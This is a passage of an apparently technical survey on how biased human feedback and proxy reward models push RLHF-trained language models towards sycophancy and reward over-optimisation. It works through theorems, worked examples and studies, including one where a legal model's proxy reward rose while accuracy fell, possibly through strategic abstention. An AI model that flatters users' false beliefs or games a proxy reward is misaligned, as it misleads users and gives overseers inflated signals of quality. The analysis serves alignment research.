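For a broad class of loss functions, Ajalloeian and Stich prove that the excess loss falls geometrically towards an error floor. In the one-parameter example, with random error of standard deviation 1, their bound on the floor is 0.02 + γ/2, where γ is the step size. A trainer can make the second term arbitrarily small by reducing the step size, but the 0.02 remains. In their simulations, a small constant bias made a visible difference only when the gradients had no random error, so a trainer with noisy gradients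 may not notice a small bias until the noise is gone.

An optimiser can still reach the minimum with a biased gradient, though more slowly, if the bias is always at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of the true gradient's size. The bias then shrinks as the optimiser nears the minimum. One example is sending only the largest entries of the gradient to reduce communication between computers. On a standard image dataset, Ajalloeian and Stich found that keeping 1% of the entries slowed training but led to the same training error.

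At the other extreme, there may be no floor at all. If the true loss never slopes by more than 1 and the bias is a constant 2 in the opposite direction, the parameter moves away from the optimum forever. A rater's fondness for agreement is closer to a constant bias than to a proportional one, because it does not fade as the model approaches the behaviour the trainer wants. (The theorem covers losses whose slope is small only near the minimum. The loss of a large neural network need not be like this, so the formula gives the form of the problem but not a figure for a language model.)

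### Regret on the signal and regret on the true objective

Ghasemi and Crowley prove a corresponding regret result for a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. Their proof compares the action that has the highest average signal to the one that has the highest true value, and assumes that these are different actions. Let δ be the difference in average signal between the first action and the action with the next-highest signal, and let Δ be the amount by which the first action's true value falls short of the highest true value.

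Each time the learner picks an action other than the one with the best signal, it loses at least δ on the signal. So if its total regret on the signal after T choices is R, it has picked other actions at most R/δ times. It has therefore picked the action with the best signal at least T − R/δ times, and each time it lost Δ in true reward. Standard algorithms keep R to the order of √(T ln T), which grows more slowly than T, so the regret on the true reward is at least TΔ minus a term of that order.

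In the example of the false belief, δ is 0.2 and Δ is 0.6. If R is exactly √(T ln T), then after 10,000 choices the learner has agreed with the user at least 8,483 times, at an average loss of at least 0.51 per choice. After a million choices, the average loss is at least 0.59. An algorithm that is better at learning from the signal settles on the worse answer sooner.

Most of this conclusion follows from the assumption that the action that scores best on the signal is truly worse than another. A learner that settles on that action loses true reward each time it chooses it. The proof adds the rate of this loss and shows that exploration and random error do not prevent it. The proof does not show that biased feedback usually ranks the wrong action first, and Shapira and colleagues' reward scores are more informative on that question.

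The proposition also does not apply directly to RLHF with a fixed KL penalty. The penalty keeps some probability on every response the base policy can produce, so regret on the signal grows in proportion to T as well.

Ghasemi and Crowley's simulations illustrate the mechanism under extreme bias. In one, a one-legged robot should hop forward as fast as it can, but 80% of the evaluators penalise speed, and a standard learner ends up standing almost still. Their remedy, which checks evaluators against a few known facts, restored the hopping. The experimenters chose the 80% figure, so the result shows what such a majority would do but is not evidence that most real raters are biased this way.

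### Weak-to-strong generalisation

These results concern learners that fit the signal as well as they can, but a trained model can also be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. To set a ceiling for the student's performance, they also fine-tuned the larger model separately on correct labels.

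Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In a side experiment on images, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or 42%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have recovered none of that gap.

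Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but the size of the improvement varied widely by task. On 22 language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, which is the task a reward model is trained to do.

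Burns and colleagues found that the students did copy some errors. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right, but the actual students often agreed noticeably more. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points on the language benchmarks and 5 on the preference task. Finding that moment requires correct labels, which the trainer is assumed not to have.

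This pattern is to be expected from the first part of the section. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation. More surprisingly, they found that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity to learn those mistakes and no one had stopped their training early. The larger models presumably had a better grasp of the task already, so the labels mainly indicated which task to do. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for following its own confident predictions strengthened the effect. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the added term raised the median share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

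Later theorists have mostly studied what stops the student from copying everything. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is, and warns that too much training makes the student overfit to weak labels. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) followed the training of a small two-layer network on labels from a linear one. With plentiful data, the student corrected wrong labels early on, but longer training could make it worse. When data was scarce, a student that fit the labels could generalise well or badly, depending on how much data it had.

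Explanations other than early stopping are also possible. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines a student that has no more capacity than its teacher and trains to convergence. In this setting, the number of examples the teacher labels matters. When the student is larger than the teacher, the student's size matters too. These results are about simple models, and they may not all describe the same cause of what Burns and colleagues saw in GPT-4.

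### Which errors a student copies

To test whether the type of error matters, Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors for a simple classifier, the student. Some supervisors used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce their errors exactly. Others made random errors, which no student could predict. Students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate, a result that could not have been predicted from the supervisors' accuracy alone.

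*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) develops this into a theory for simple regression students. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one for a given student. A supervisor whose many mistakes follow no pattern the student can represent may be more useful than one whose fewer mistakes all follow a simple rule. The harsh morning rater's mistakes are of the first kind, and those caused by the bonus for agreement are of the second.

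The weak models in Burns and colleagues' main experiments made mistakes because the tasks were too hard for them. Such mistakes may be scattered and hard to predict, while persistent bias can be much more regular. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that theoretical work has generally assumed clean data, even though in practice both the teacher and the examples it labels often carry systematic biases. For instance, a teacher may have learned to associate a label with a demographic group.

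Human preferences, including the preference for being agreed with, also seem fairly easy to learn, since Sharma and colleagues' simple regression predicted them about as well as a large preference model did. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors. They warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason, and because their student models' pretraining data probably included many of the benchmark tasks in some form.

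Their preference task is also limited as evidence about human bias. Its "correct" labels were human raters' choices, and the weak supervisor was a small model trained to predict them. A student that recovered the whole gap would have overcome the small model's errors, but it would predict the raters' choices as well as a model trained on them directly, including any that came from a preference for being agreed with.

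## Why feedback alone cannot reveal its own bias

The example of the false belief stipulates that the agreeing answer's signal of 1.2 consists of a true value of 0.4 and a bias of 0.8. A trainer who has only the ratings doesn't know this split. Suppose the trainer wants whatever the raters value. The raters may value correct information but err towards agreement when rating, or they may really want an assistant that agrees with them.

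| What the raters are like | True value of correcting | True value of agreeing | Bias for agreeing | Agreeing answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They value truth but err towards agreement | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 55% |
| They value agreement and rate accurately | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 55% |
| They value agreement even more but are embarrassed to show it | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 55% |

The trainer should teach the assistant to correct users in the first case and to agree with them in the other two, yet the ratings are the same in all three. Ratings determine only the sum V + b. Statisticians call a quantity like V non-identifiable: different values of it produce the same distribution of data, so even unlimited data cannot show which value is correct.

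Ratings of other prompts also can't show whether raters value agreement or favour it by mistake, because raters could make the same mistake on thousands of prompts. Consistency between raters doesn't show this either, since people can share a mistake as well as a value. Wen and colleagues found evidence that raters made mistakes on the same programs, but only because the researchers also had test results showing which programs were correct.

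### Goals and decision procedures

Armstrong and Mindermann study a general version of this problem, in which a machine observes a person's behaviour and tries to infer their reward function R, which describes what they want. People don't always act in their own interest, so the machine must also infer a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The machine looks for a planner and reward function that satisfy p(R) = π, where π is the person's observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows π perfectly, to separate the problem from any shortage of data.

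Even then, every reward function R fits the person's policy π, because there is a planner that ignores R and always returns π. Some other ambiguities in inferring rewards disappear if the machine can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments, but this one may remain however many it sees, because a suitable planner can account for any behaviour in any environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards. It implies that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible in that environment under some reward function that fits the evidence. This is a worst case, and the theorem does not show that such a reward function is likely.

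A planner that ignores what the person wants seems absurd, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule it out. Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy π:

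| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | Hates everything they do |

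A short program can build each of these pairs from π. Any other pair that fits must also contain enough information to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than these three. A preference for simplicity therefore ranks all three near the top. The second pair is not unusual, since a trainer who treats the ratings as an accurate report of what raters value assumes much the same thing.

The preference for simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its negative. If we replace R with −R in a sensible pair (p, R), and replace p with a planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour is unchanged. The program is only slightly longer. The new pair describes a person who usually gets what they want as someone who wants the opposite and usually fails to get it.

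Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible description of a person is more complex than the three degenerate ones. A sensible description must include the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. When Slovic and Tversky asked about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

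These points show that a sensible description is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. Perhaps human behaviour really comes from goals and a fallible planner, and the shortest program for it describes just these. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they need that program to produce π. The argument may also prove too much. One can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in equally silly ways, such as empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

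This objection weakens the further claim but not the argument about opposites. The negated version of the sensible pair is almost as simple as the original. Always choosing the shortest program might still rule out the negated version, but only by a few symbols, and that margin depends on the programming language, so it is a poor basis for choosing between a goal and its opposite. With ratings, simplicity may even favour the wrong answer, because "raters value agreement" is simpler than "raters value truth but err towards agreement", which needs an error term.

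### What assumptions about human error can recover

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the inference is hopeless. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. So people must share some beliefs, not learned from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, and hope that a minimal set will be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

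The simplest assumption is that raters make only random errors. Under this assumption, the feedback gives an exact value for the difference in true value between two answers, but in the false-belief example it ranks the worse answer higher.

A more modest assumption specifies only the direction of the bias, with raters sometimes erring towards agreement but never towards correction. Then a correcting answer with a higher signal than an agreeing one must also have the higher true value. Correction scored higher on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested. If the reward models they used reflect what raters would say, the assumption implies that correcting answers are better on average for those prompts. It doesn't determine which kind of answer is better for the prompts on which agreement scored higher, which are the ones the trainer was worried about.

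A limit on the size of the bias would help in some of these cases. If the bonus for agreement is at most 0.5, an agreeing answer that leads by 0.7 must be better by at least 0.2. With the lead of 0.2 in the example, the true difference could be anything from −0.3 to 0.2, so either answer could be better. But the actual bias in the example is 0.8, so the limit is false and this range doesn't contain the true difference of −0.6. The trainer couldn't detect this mistake from the ratings.

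One can also assume that people have a specific bias and estimate its strength together with their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite two papers by Evans and colleagues that do this for biases in planning. One such bias is hyperbolic discounting, which gives so much weight to immediate rewards that people abandon their own plans when a temptation is close. For example, someone might delete a game from their phone every morning and reinstall it every evening. A person with stable goals and no bias would be unlikely to do this, so the pattern is evidence of a bias, and its details are evidence of the bias's strength.

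Raters may be inconsistent in a similar way. They might say in general that an assistant should correct false beliefs, and then prefer the answer that agrees with theirs. We could see the conflict in the data, but we couldn't tell from the data which of the two is the mistake. Under one model, the general statement is the rater's real preference and the choice is a lapse. Under another, raters want agreement and only claim to want the truth. The first model is the usual one, and it may well be right, but it is a normative assumption. Asking raters about their values doesn't avoid the problem because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, the answers can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

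Modest assumptions about the bias restore some identification. More specific assumptions about its direction, size or form restore more, but we often cannot test them using the ratings.

### Gaikwad's lower bound

In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to calculate how much feedback a learner needs when raters are wrong about a small share of cases. Most of the eighteen "laws" in this working paper are informal patterns, such as sycophancy and reward hacking. The two main theorems concern a simple model with two possible answers, A and B. On most prompts the answers are equally good and raters choose at random. On a share α of prompts, one answer has a reward of ½ + γ and the other ½ − γ. The better answer on all of these prompts is A in one possible world and B in the other. In both worlds, raters choose the better answer on these prompts with probability ½ − ε, so they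 are wrong slightly more often than right.

The learner makes n comparison queries and then chooses a policy. If it picks the wrong answer for the biased prompts, its average loss over all prompts is L = 2αγ. Gaikwad claims in the abstract that any learner needs "exponentially many samples" to tell the worlds apart. An oracle that flags the biased prompts supposedly removes this "exponential barrier".

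The mathematics does not support an exponential barrier. On a biased prompt, A wins with probability ½ − ε in one world and ½ + ε in the other. The KL divergence between these two outcomes is

κ(ε) = 2ε × ln((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε))

which is about 8ε² when ε is small. If prompts arrive at random, only a share α of the comparisons contain any information, so n comparisons provide at most nακ(ε) on average. A standard inequality for choosing between two hypotheses then implies that in at least one of the worlds

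expected loss ≥ (L/4) × exp(−nακ(ε))

(Gaikwad's proof has ½ where the standard inequality gives ¼, and treats 8ε² as an upper limit on κ when it is slightly too low. Neither slip affects the point.)

The exponent is negative, so the minimum loss shrinks exponentially as the learner collects more comparisons. Suppose α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, which makes κ about 0.081. To reach an expected loss of L/40, which means choosing wrongly 2.5% of the time, the learner needs at least ln(10)/(0.05 × 0.081), or about 570, comparisons. Reducing the loss by another factor of ten raises this minimum by only about 570.

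This is a lower limit, so a learner may need more. Suppose the oracle flags the biased prompts and the learner knows that raters tend to be wrong on them. The learner can then choose whichever answer loses the majority of comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its expected value, this choice is wrong with probability at most exp(−2mε²) after m comparisons. About 185 comparisons are enough for a 2.5% error rate. Since one prompt in twenty is biased, the learner needs about 3,700 random prompts to find 185 biased ones, or fewer if it can ask about the same prompt repeatedly.

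Without the flag, the learner can count the comparisons on all prompts together. The biased prompts then move A's overall win rate only half a percentage point from 50%, and about 74,000 comparisons are enough. With the flag, the simple counting method needs about one-twentieth as many in this example. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than one from an exponential number of comparisons to a constant number.

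Gaikwad's first theorem is also overstated for rare cases. It gives a loss of at least γ/5 for any share α of biased prompts up to one quarter, when the number of queries is small enough. But with α = 0.05, a learner that is always wrong on the biased prompts loses only γ/10. The proof gives γ/5 only when α is above one fifth. The possible loss from the "rare edge cases" that Gaikwad emphasises in the abstract is small because those cases are rare.

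### Knowing where the bias is but not which way it points

A learner can solve this problem with a few thousand comparisons because it knows the direction of the bias. In both of Gaikwad's worlds, raters are wrong more often than right on the biased prompts, so the learner can do the opposite of what most raters say. A trainer with real feedback seldom knows this. If raters might also be right more often than wrong, there are four worlds to consider. With ε = 0.1, the win rates on the prompts in question are:

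| Better answer | Raters choose the better answer | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% of the time | 40% |
| B | 40% of the time | 60% |
| A | 60% of the time | 60% |
| B | 60% of the time | 40% |

Gaikwad's model contains only the first two rows, which have different win rates. The first and last rows both have a win rate of 40%, although the better answer is A in one and B in the other. A learner that sees 40% can only guess between them. Its expected loss will be at least L/2 in at least one of these two worlds, however many queries it makes. Flagging the prompts as unreliable doesn't help either, because the flag is the same in both worlds. In the same way, the trainer can't tell from the raters' feedback whether they value agreement or err towards it.

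The second theorem, which is supposed to show that the flag is enough, goes wrong at this point. In the proof, the learner collects many comparisons on a flagged prompt and adopts the answer that wins most of them. But Gaikwad has defined the raters as more often wrong than right on these prompts. With 185 comparisons and ε = 0.1, the learner would adopt the worse answer at least 97.5% of the time, and more data would make this more likely. The proof reaches the opposite conclusion because it replaces the defined feedback with the true difference plus a smaller error. Such feedback favours the better answer on average, so a learner could follow the majority without any flag.

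The abstract of Gaikwad's last revision, from September 2025, has a different formula for the number of queries needed with the flag, on the order of 1/(αε²). This is about right for a learner that reverses the majority, but such a learner needs to know the direction of the bias as well as its location.

### Information from outside the channel

A smaller result in the paper holds up better. Gaikwad shows that an oracle gives the learner no new information if its output depends only on the feedback the learner already has. This follows from information theory, because processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. The result applies to statistics on how often raters agree, a reward model's confidence in its own scores, and any bias detector trained only on the same ratings. These may reveal patterns a trainer had overlooked, but they cannot show whether a pattern reflects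 the raters' values or a mistake.

Gaikwad suggests several ways to build the oracle. One is a causal probe, which compares preferences under changed conditions. For example, a trainer could show raters the same answer twice, once when it agrees with the user's stated belief and once when it doesn't. The difference in ratings would measure how much raters reward agreement, but the trainer would still have to decide whether to count that as bias. Gaikwad also suggests passing doubtful cases to people. This adds information if those people know more or have more time than the original raters, and the trainer needs a reason other than the ratings to believe they do.

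Sometimes the trainer needs very little outside information. If the bias has the same direction on every flagged prompt, the trainer can find that direction from one flagged prompt whose better answer is known and enough ratings to see which answer most raters prefer. In the false-belief example, if agreeing leads by 0.2 in the ratings but the trainer knows it is actually 0.6 worse on that prompt, the bias towards agreeing is 0.8. Using the same correction on another prompt requires the further assumption that the bias there is also 0.8.

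Trainers can get information from outside the feedback through audits, trusted labels, or waiting to see how advice turns out. They can also decide what counts as bias. For example, someone building a medical assistant may decide that agreeing with a false belief about a drug has no value, even if every user enjoys it. The raters' preference for agreement then counts as bias because the trainer has chosen an objective that differs from what the raters value.

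## How optimisation amplifies a bias

Suppose agreeing with a false belief gets a signal of 1.2, but the trainer has decided it is worth only 0.4, so the remaining 0.8 is bias. How much harm this bias does depends on how strongly training favours high signals. Shapira and colleagues work out this relationship for a policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty. They take the reward r as given, regardless of which raters or reward model produced it. Here r is the signal without random error, which is the value V plus the bias b.

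### The best policy is a reweighted base policy

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective for a policy π with base policy π₀ is

average of r under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

and the policy that maximises it is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) under the base policy. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

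r(y) = (1/β) × (log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + log Z)

If we put this into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel. For any policy π, what remains is

(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy.

In the false-belief example with β = 10, an agreeing answer has weight e^12 and a correcting answer has weight e^10. This multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, raising them from 0.43 to 3.17. The probability of agreement rises from 30% to 76%. A policy that always agreed would receive a higher signal but incur a larger penalty. After the penalty, the base policy scores 1.06, constant agreement scores 1.08, and agreeing 76% of the time scores 1.11.

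| Tilt strength β | Agreement | Average signal | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 30% | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 34% | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 54% | 1.11 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 76% | 1.15 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 96% | 1.19 | 0.42 |

A trainer who looks only at the signal sees steady improvement.

The bias is 0.8 in every row, but its effect grows because β multiplies it in the exponent. Since the reward is the sum V + b, the weight is the product of e^(βV) and e^(βb). At β = 10, the true values alone would multiply the odds of agreement by e^−6 and reduce agreement to about 0.1%. The bias multiplies the odds by e^8, or nearly 3,000, more than offsetting this. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) splits the weight similarly and proves that if the reward equals true quality, this kind of training never lowers average quality, however strong the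 pressure. If the reward also contains a spurious component, the weight gains an extra factor, which can dominate as the pressure increases.

### The change in a behaviour is a covariance

The same weights determine how any other property of the responses changes. Let g(y) be a number that describes a response, such as its length, its true value, or 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g under the new policy is the base policy's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Since Z is itself the base policy's average of e^(βr), subtracting the old average of g gives

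change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. Here the averages are over the base policy's responses to one prompt. Training therefore makes a behaviour more common exactly when the responses that show it have more weight on average than those that don't.

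When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately β × Cov(g, r). If the base policy shows a behaviour with probability p, this covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between responses with and without the behaviour. In the example it is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042. At β = 1, the approximation gives a 4.2 percentage point rise in agreement, and the exact rise is 4.4 points.

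For stronger pressure, one can think of β as increasing in many small steps. At each step, the average of g changes at a rate equal to Cov(g, r) under the policy reached so far. If g is the signal itself, this covariance is the variance of the signal, which can't be negative, so the average signal never falls. If g is the true value, the rate is

Cov(V, V + b) = Var(V) + Cov(V, b)

The second term is negative if the bias favours worse responses. Under the base policy in the example, the two terms are 0.076 and −0.101, so the true value falls from the start. Gaikwad derives the same rates but reweights prompts, whereas Shapira and colleagues reweight responses. In RLHF the policy chooses responses but not the questions users ask, so Shapira and colleagues' version is the relevant one.

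A base policy that is confident of the facts, and so almost never agrees with a false belief, is safe from amplification only under moderate optimisation pressure. Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor p(1 − p) that such a policy is effectively safe. But if it agrees 1% of the time and agreeing earns 0.2 more reward, β = 10 raises agreement to 7% and β = 30 raises it to 80%.

### Best-of-N

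In best-of-N sampling, a response wins if none of the other N − 1 responses scores higher. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than y. The chance that y beats N − 1 independent rivals is then U(y)^(N−1), and

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This formula assumes that no two responses tie. In the example, all agreeing answers have the same signal, as do all correcting ones, so counting directly is easier. With N = 4, the user receives a correction only if all four answers are corrections. The probability of that is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so agreement rises to 76%, the same as with β = 10.

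The two methods match here because of the numbers chosen. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while the exponential weights also depend on the gap between them. If the bias were 0.61, agreement would score 0.01 higher than correction. Best-of-4 would still choose agreement 76% of the time, but training at β = 10 would raise its share only to 32%. Best-of-4 would choose agreement less than 1% of the time if the bias were 0.59, because correction would then score 0.01 higher. Real scores vary within each kind of answer, so the switch would be more gradual, but a small bias can still have a large effect under best-of-N when the true values are close.

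### Rare responses with very high rewards

The average reward of each kind of answer determines the direction of change only when optimisation pressure is weak. Under strong pressure, a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1. Of the correcting answers, 99% have a reward of 0, and the other 1%, which are exceptionally well written, have a reward of 2. The average reward for correcting answers is then only 0.02.

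If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, agreement rises to 67% at β = 2. It then falls back to 30% at about β = 4.6 and to 1.4% at β = 8, where the policy mostly produces the rare, excellent corrections.

A reward model that favours correction on average may still push a policy towards agreement if it gives a few agreeing answers extremely high scores. Such scores are more likely when the reward model's error has heavy tails. Testing the reward model on a sample of answers may not reveal the problem. If 1% of agreeing answers have such scores, a random sample of 64 agreeing answers has a 53% chance of containing none of them.

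### Do reward models favour agreement?

The theory gives the direction of change for a given reward, but not how often real reward models favour agreement. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The prompts came from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds a user's opinion to existing factual questions. The user either suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or questions the answer the model has just given.

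The researchers obtained agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user's view, and correcting answers by instructing it to put accuracy first. All three reward models, which had roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the agreeing answer higher on a similar share of prompts. That share was slightly higher when the user questioned the model's answer.

Best-of-N, applied to a different model, then moved behaviour towards whichever kind of answer had the higher average reward. This is partly expected, since selecting by a reward that favours agreement will usually select agreement. But the test also shows that the average rewards predicted the direction of change even though they came from answers another model had written under explicit instructions, and even though best-of-N can apply strong optimisation pressure.

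The 30 to 40% figure is a less certain measure of sycophancy. An instruction to support the user changes an answer's tone as well as its content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. They acknowledge that some of the measured preference may be for an encouraging style. Some prompts also contain no clear mistake. In one listed template, the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt asks for the assistant's favourite colour. They also found that a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the model it started from, but this result comes from a single pair of models.

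### Random error and the optimizer's curse

Selection also favours responses whose scores are too high by chance. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse.

If the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected share of a selected gain that is real is

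Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(ε))

With equal variances, this share is one half. A response that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be truly 1 point better than average. If the true value and the error each have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-N gives these average gains:

| N | Gain in signal | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

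When the errors in a signal are random, further optimisation widens the gap between signal and true value but never lowers the true value. The response with the highest signal is still the best choice, though the trainer may overestimate its value, and a second rating would correct that estimate. A persistent bias can make that response the wrong choice, and a second rating would have the same bias.

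A growing gap between the signal and the true value is therefore not enough to show that optimisation has gone too far. Showing that requires measuring the true value and checking whether it falls.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated the scores from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true value. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They used these labels to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded the gold score.

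The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − c × log d)

where a and c are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2c), and by d = a/c the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so its success at the higher values was a real prediction.

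The exponential weights can explain the initial rise. If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation s, a tilt of β raises its average by βs² and produces a KL divergence of β²s²/2. The gain is therefore s × √(2 × KL), which is proportional to d. If the proxy's error were normal and independent of the gold score, the gold score would keep rising along with the reward. Gao and colleagues conclude from the gold score's later fall that the error cannot have been both normal and independent.

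Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

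The simulated raters in this experiment were right by definition, so the curves show the effect of a reward model learning its raters' preferences imperfectly, not the effect of bias in the raters. If the gold model gave higher scores to answers that agree with the user, agreement would count as true value, and the gold score could keep rising while the policy became more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues' theory covers both sources of error because it applies to any fixed reward.

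Later work found a similar decline without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, and uses GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score to evaluate the results. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Penalising long responses did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

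Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the gain in true value grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the trainer allows. In their theoretical model, the true values of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The KL limit then caps the gain at σ√(2K), the same square root as before. The data impose another cap, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and the policy has no evidence that any other response is better than average. If a share p of all responses could answer a given prompt, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

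This cap rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 0.5, going from 10,000 to 100 million raises it only from 4.3σ to 6.1σ. A trainer who lets K grow faster than the logarithm of the data therefore gains little and risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in their results.

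The simulated raters either made no mistakes or made only random ones. If real raters share a bias b, their comparisons provide information about V + b, the true value plus the bias, so the same argument limits the gain in that sum. More data would then let the trainer raise the signal further, with no guarantee that the true value would also rise.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes an efficient way to measure the effect of best-of-N. The method is to draw 256 responses to a prompt, rank them by the proxy's score, and calculate the chance that each would score highest among N of them picked at random. Weighting the gold scores by these chances gives the expected gold score for any N up to 256 without new samples. The KL divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. For best-of-4 this limit is 0.64, but in the false-belief example the actual divergence is 0.45 because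 of the ties.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a much more abrupt failure in a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% to 33%. A before-and-after comparison on a larger sample of 320 held-out examples is more convincing. Training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The trained model's answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so some of the lost accuracy may come from the model avoiding an answer.

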